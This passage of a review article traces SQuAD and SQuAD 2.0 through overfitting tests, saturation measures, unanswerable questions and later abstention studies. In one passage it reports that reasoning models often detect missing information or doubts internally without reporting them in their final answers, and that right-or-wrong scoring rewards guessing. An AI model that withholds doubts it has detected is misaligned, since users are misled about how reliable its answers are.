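If the new questions come from the same pool as the old ones, the second bracket should be close to zero, and a large drop would point to overfitting. To test this, Miller and colleagues rebuilt the Stanford procedure, using the original code where they could get it, and collected 7,938 questions on 48 more Wikipedia articles from the same list of 10,000. They did the same with New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, collecting about 10,000 questions for each. Because teams had submitted working programs to CodaLab, they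 could run more than 100 of the competition entries unchanged.

The table shows how many F1 points each group lost relative to its SQuAD score:

| New test | Average of the models | BERT | Practised people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |

The Wikipedia row is strong evidence against overfitting. The models' scores fell little, and the scores of people, who had nothing to overfit, fell slightly more. XLNet, which came at the end of three years of competition, went from 95.1 to 92.3, and the practised people went from 95.1 to 92.4. Only three models scored conspicuously higher on the public development questions than on the hidden test, and their makers had trained them on the development questions.

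On Reddit and Amazon text, however, people lost about 3 points and the average model lost 14 or more. Nobody had planted a distracting sentence in these passages or selected questions that the models got wrong, so Bowman's complaint about tests built to trick a model doesn't apply. These results are a better guide than AddSent to how a SQuAD system of that period would have performed on ordinary writing.

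The cause is less clear. Miller and colleagues compared the new tests with SQuAD by answer type, by the 2016 paper's measure of syntactic divergence, and by the reasoning required in a hand-labelled sample. About a fifth of the Reddit and Amazon questions needed world knowledge, compared with 8% in SQuAD. But when they adjusted for each difference in turn, most of the drop remained.

The results also suggest that higher leaderboard scores reflected more than a better command of SQuAD's quirks, since systems that did better on SQuAD did better on all four new tests. On Amazon reviews, each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.36 extra points. One version of BiDAF lost 21.0 points there, while a variant of XLNet lost 9.2. Training on more varied questions helped some systems further. On both Reddit and Amazon, Delphi, which was trained on six datasets, beat every model trained only on SQuAD,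 though it still trailed people. Many other systems with the same extra data improved little.

### Saturation

SQuAD was still useful for comparing systems after they passed the human score. The best EM rose another 8 points after January 2018. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable, regardless of how people score.

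Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅, with the uncertainty in that gap:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

The index approaches 1 as the top models' scores get closer together. Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of test questions so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the comparison.

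SQuAD 2.0 is one of the 60 benchmarks in the study by Akhtar and colleagues. The five best EM scores on Stanford's leaderboard run from 90.679 to 90.939, a difference of 23 questions out of 8,862, and the formula gives an index of 0.996. The choice of m affects the index a good deal, because it treats those 8,862 questions as if there were 94. With all of them counted, the index falls to 0.698, just under the 0.7 at which Akhtar and colleagues start to call saturation high. In their own checks, counting every question barely changed the ranking of benchmarks, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band.

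By the study's standard measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. The trend with age wasn't statistically significant, and the study compares old benchmarks with new ones instead of tracking each one over time, so it gives only a rough idea of how fast benchmarks saturate. Models took more than two years to overtake the human F1 score on SQuAD 1.1, and on many recent benchmarks the best models became hard to tell apart in less time than that.

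Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that secret test questions slow saturation, though only four of their benchmarks had them. SQuAD's history is consistent with this. Its secret test set exposed models trained on the development questions, but systems that hadn't been trained on them still bunched near the top. Akhtar and colleagues are also careful not to treat saturation as a failure. If a test measures a clearly defined skill well, many high scores may simply mean that models have mastered it. That is a fair description of SQuAD 1.1 by 2021, if the skill is picking answers out of Wikipedia paragraphs, but Miller and colleagues' results are a reason not to extend it to reading in general.

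Liang was later the first author of *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a 2023 paper. Akhtar and colleagues describe HELM as a "living" benchmark that its makers keep updating. It measures accuracy, fairness, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and other properties across many kinds of task. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that measuring several things helps a benchmark stay informative, but HELM was not among the 60 benchmarks they analysed. Regular updates alone don't guarantee that a benchmark stays informative, since LiveBench, whose makers also update it, had an index of 0.99.

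## SQuAD 2.0 and questions without an answer

Because SQuAD 1.1 guarantees that the paragraph contains an answer, a system can choose the span that seems most related to the question without checking that the text supports it. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang called this guarantee one root cause of two faults that earlier work had exposed in such systems, which matched types and keywords and failed on distracting sentences. They made this argument in their June 2018 paper on SQuAD 2.0, on which Rajpurkar and Jia shared first authorship. For the new dataset, they kept most of the existing questions and added 53,775 that the paragraphs don't answer, so a system had to either pick a span or abstain.

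### Relevance and a plausible wrong answer

Rajpurkar and colleagues required each unanswerable question to be relevant, meaning that it had to concern the paragraph's topic and mention things in it. Without this rule, a question about whales could be paired with a paragraph about the Reformation, and a program could reject it by counting shared words. They also required the paragraph to contain a plausible wrong answer, a span of the type the question asks for. If the question is "What company was founded in 1992?" and the paragraph names no company, a program that only looks for company names will correctly abstain without understanding the paragraph.

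A paragraph from the article on the Endangered Species Act meets both requirements. It mentions the Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929, a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. One worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph describes the treaty but never names it. A program that looks for shared words will find "1937" and "treaty", which suggest that the answer is nearby. A program that looks for the name of a law will find the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which the worker marked as the plausible wrong answer. To abstain for the right reason, a reader has to notice that the Bald Eagle Protection Act is a different law from a different year.

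Crowdworkers wrote the questions one article at a time for $10.50 an hour. They could write up to five questions per paragraph, with a suggested time of seven minutes. They saw the paragraph's existing questions for inspiration, and the instructions included an example of how a small edit could make a question unanswerable. It changed a question about what decentralization is "according to the United Nations Development Programme" to ask what it is "according to the local government". The group discarded the work of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer questions on an article, since these workers had often struggled with the task and given up.

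Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 of the new development questions and sorted them by what made them unanswerable:

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped name, number or date | 21% | The text gives a projection from the Third Assessment Report, and the question asks about the fourth |
| Antonym | 20% | An extinction let rainforests spread, and the question asks which extinction led to their decline |
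| Mutually exclusive condition | 15% | A broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers, and the question asks what it gave away unconditionally |
| Negation | 9% | Pharmacies outsource risky preparations, and the question asks what they have never outsourced |
| Impossible condition | 4% | Troops left a city and later came back, and the question asks after which battle they left for good |
| Other cases where the text gives no answer | 24% | The text links a bacterium to the Black Death, and the question asks who discovered it |
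| Answerable after all | 7% | |

The first two types involve the same kinds of substitution that AddSent makes automatically, but they cover only 41% of the sample. The last row counts errors in the dataset, where a question marked unanswerable does have an answer. A careful reader who answers such a question correctly scores zero on it, and if 7% of the unanswerable test questions are like this, that reader loses about 3.4 points overall. The sample has only 100 questions, so a true share anywhere from roughly 3% to 14% would be consistent with it.

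### Scoring and the abstention threshold

On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any answer scores 0, for both EM and F1. Abstaining on an answerable question scores 0. Of the 8,862 test questions, 4,332 have no answer, so a program that always abstains scores 48.9%. A program that never abstains would probably do worse. Even with an F1 of 85.8 on the answerable questions, it would score only about 44 overall.

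Rajpurkar and colleagues tested three systems that estimate the probability that a question has no answer and abstain when the estimate is above a threshold. A higher threshold makes a system answer more often. They set each system's threshold to the value that gave the best F1 on the development questions, then used that threshold on the hidden test set.

| F1 on the hidden test | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
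|---|---|---|
| BiDAF with a no-answer option | 77.3 | 62.1 |
| DocumentQA | 81.0 | 62.3 |
| DocumentQA with ELMo | 85.8 | 66.3 |
| People | 91.2 | 89.5 |

DocumentQA with ELMo, which supplies word representations from a pretrained language model, scored 5.4 points below humans on SQuAD 1.1 and 23.2 points below them on SQuAD 2.0. Its SQuAD 2.0 score was closer to that of the program that always abstains than to the human score.

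These systems had trained on 43,498 unanswerable questions of the same kind. Similar training had taught a model to handle AddSent's sentences in their usual form. To test whether automatically generated questions would have been as hard, the group built two other sets. One paired existing questions with other paragraphs from the same article that shared many of their words. The other altered existing questions with AddSent's automatic word swaps. After training on each kind, the best system scored 83.0 F1 on the first set and 89.6 on the second, compared with 67.6 on the SQuAD 2.0 development questions.

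The plausible wrong answers also worked as intended. When systems answered an unanswerable question, their answer exactly matched the one the worker had highlighted in 48.6% to 55.0% of cases. When people made the same mistake, their answer matched in 46.4% of cases, so they tended to choose the same spans.

The general difficulty of the unanswerable questions is open to dispute. According to *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024), Mark Yatskar found in 2019 that they often follow a few patterns, such as false premises and missing information, and are generally easy to detect. A system built on BERT had passed the human score on the leaderboard by March 2019, which fits his view.

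### Abstaining on other kinds of text

That score would mean more if the skill carried over to text from other sources. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, trained the large version of BERT on SQuAD 2.0 and then tested it on simple "where" and "when" questions about single sentences from a collection of event descriptions. For example, the sentence "John was born in New York" doesn't say where John married, but it does contain a place that a careless reader might choose. It also doesn't say when he was born, and it contains no date that could be mistaken for the answer.

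The model correctly abstained on 78.4% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0's development set. On the new sentences, it abstained on 20.8% of the questions with a tempting wrong answer and only 28.5% of those without one. The second figure is more surprising, because any system that checked for a date or a place should have got those questions right. This may be partly because SQuAD 2.0's workers had to make sure every paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer, so the model was trained on few questions where nothing of the right type was present.

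Sulem and colleagues got better results by first training the model on about 393,000 pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Abstention rose to 46.4% on the tempting questions and 75.6% on the others. When they merged "implies" and "leaves open" into one label, the model did slightly better on SQuAD 2.0 (82.6 F1 compared with 81.9) but much worse on the new sentences, where it abstained on only 26.0% of the tempting questions and 47.2% of the others. Anyone choosing between the two models by SQuAD 2.0 score would have picked the one that abstained less on unfamiliar text.

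It would be useful for a system to abstain not only when a question is unanswerable, but also when the question has a clear answer that the system will get wrong. Amita Kamath, Jia and Liang studied this second problem in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). They trained the base version of BERT on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets, such as news or trivia. Every question had an answer. BERT got 81% of the SQuAD questions exactly right, but between 18% and 48% of the questions in the other datasets.

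The simplest policy is to answer only when c, the probability of the model's best answer, is at least some threshold γ. Raising γ lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and usually raises its accuracy on those it answers. But the same c corresponded to different accuracy on different text. When c was 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time elsewhere, so with a single threshold it answered too many unfamiliar questions.

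Kamath and colleagues added a calibrator, a separate program that predicts whether BERT's answer is right from the lengths of the passage and answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on questions from SQuAD and from a third dataset that was not in the test. The share of questions the system could answer at 80% accuracy rose from 48.2% to 56.1%. A perfect calibrator would have reached 74.9%. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from the marking, since 62% of the confident errors in one sample were valid alternative answers or slightly different spans.

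They also found that training on SQuAD 2.0 made almost no difference. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the error with the calibrator was 18.4% for a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 and 18.5% for one trained on SQuAD 1.1. The reverse didn't work either, since using the calibrator's confidence to flag the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 gave 54.0 EM, compared with 48.9 for the simple baseline. These results suggest that SQuAD 2.0 trained models to spot missing information in familiar paragraphs but did little to help them predict their own mistakes.

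### Abstention in larger models

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) included SQuAD 2.0 as one of 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench*, a broader test from Meta of whether models abstain from answering. Abstaining includes saying "I don't know", asking for a missing detail or pointing out a false assumption. They tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Meta's Llama. Another model labelled each response as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

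Qwen 2.5 32B had the best average, abstaining on 71% of the questions where it should have. GPT-4o abstained on 69%. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores. A version of Llama 3.3 trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 fell from 66% to 46%, and s1.1, a reasoning version of Qwen 2.5 from a project that included Liang, fell from 71% to 43%. Both answered more of the answerable questions correctly than the models they were built on. Their reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found internal signs that reasoning models detect an unsolvable problem without reporting it.

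Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but later work found similar results. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues tested reasoning models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All abstained less reliably than people did on similar questions. The models often identified the missing information in the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning. A training reward that penalised reasoning past that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested robot instructions paired with images and found that GPT-5.4 abstained less when it reasoned more.

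How often models abstain still varies widely with the setting. Qwen 2.5 32B was the best model on AbstentionBench, but in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) it said "I don't know" to only 23.7% of 97 questions with no supporting evidence, while Claude 4.5 Haiku did so for 79.4%. Related text makes abstaining harder, which was an assumption behind the design of SQuAD 2.0. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), ten models that could look up passages abstained on 57.4% of unanswerable questions when the question stood alone and on 50.9% when it came with a scenario.

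### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucination partly on how researchers score tests. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Guessing therefore scores better whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. A developer who trains for high scores on such tests will end up with a model that guesses.

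SQuAD 2.0 gives credit for abstaining only when the paragraph has no answer. Let u be the probability that a question is unanswerable and p the probability that the system's best span is right. Abstaining scores u on average and answering scores p, so the system should answer whenever p is greater than u. If u is 0.30 and p is 0.35, the system should answer even though it will be wrong 65% of the time. If it is sure that an answer exists but has little idea which span is right, it should always guess, because a wrong answer and abstaining both score zero. This scoring rewards a system for detecting that the answer is missing, but not for abstaining when its answer is likely to be wrong, which is the kind of caution that Kamath and colleagues studied.

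The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and a model that is 85% sure expects to lose half a point by answering.

Models don't reliably follow such rules. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes one study in which models abstained at nearly the same rate regardless of the stated penalty, and another in which a plain instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. These results weaken the case for penalties as a quick fix at test time. They have less bearing on the longer-term argument that developers would train different models if the main leaderboards penalized wrong answers. *The Missing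 "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly argues that better training methods will stay isolated until leaderboards change.

### SQuAD 2.0 in 2026

Recent models do well on SQuAD 2.0 itself. In *SAGE-QA*, a study from November, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) gave several models 10,000 of its development questions. Without training on the dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2 EM and Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.7. Claude answered 426 of the 5,010 questions labelled unanswerable (8.5%) and Gemini 564 (11.3%). Smaller open models needed training. Llama 3 8B answered 51.1% of the unanswerable questions before training and 11.9% after training on 87,000 SQuAD 2.0 examples. Llama 3.3 70B reached 94.2 EM after similar training, above the leaderboard's best of 90.9, but the leaderboard uses a hidden test, while the development questions have been public since 2018.

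Many of the remaining answers counted as errors may be correct. Sekharan and colleagues showed a separate OpenAI model the passage, the question and the answer, but not the dataset's label. It judged 385 of Claude's 426 answers and 517 of Gemini's 564 to be correct. If those judgments were right, at least 7.7% of the 5,010 supposedly unanswerable questions have an answer in the text based on Claude's answers, and at least 10.3% based on Gemini's. Claude and Gemini would then each have wrongly answered fewer than 1% of the questions. Both estimates of answerable questions are close to the 7% that Rajpurkar and colleagues found by hand.

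The judge could also have made mistakes, since the workers in 2018 wrote each unanswerable question so that the paragraph would contain a plausible wrong answer. Sekharan and colleagues do not resolve the disagreement. The marking also affects the answerable questions, where Gemini led Claude by 1.5 points on exact match, but Claude led by 1.1 when the judge accepted answers that meant the same as a reference answer.
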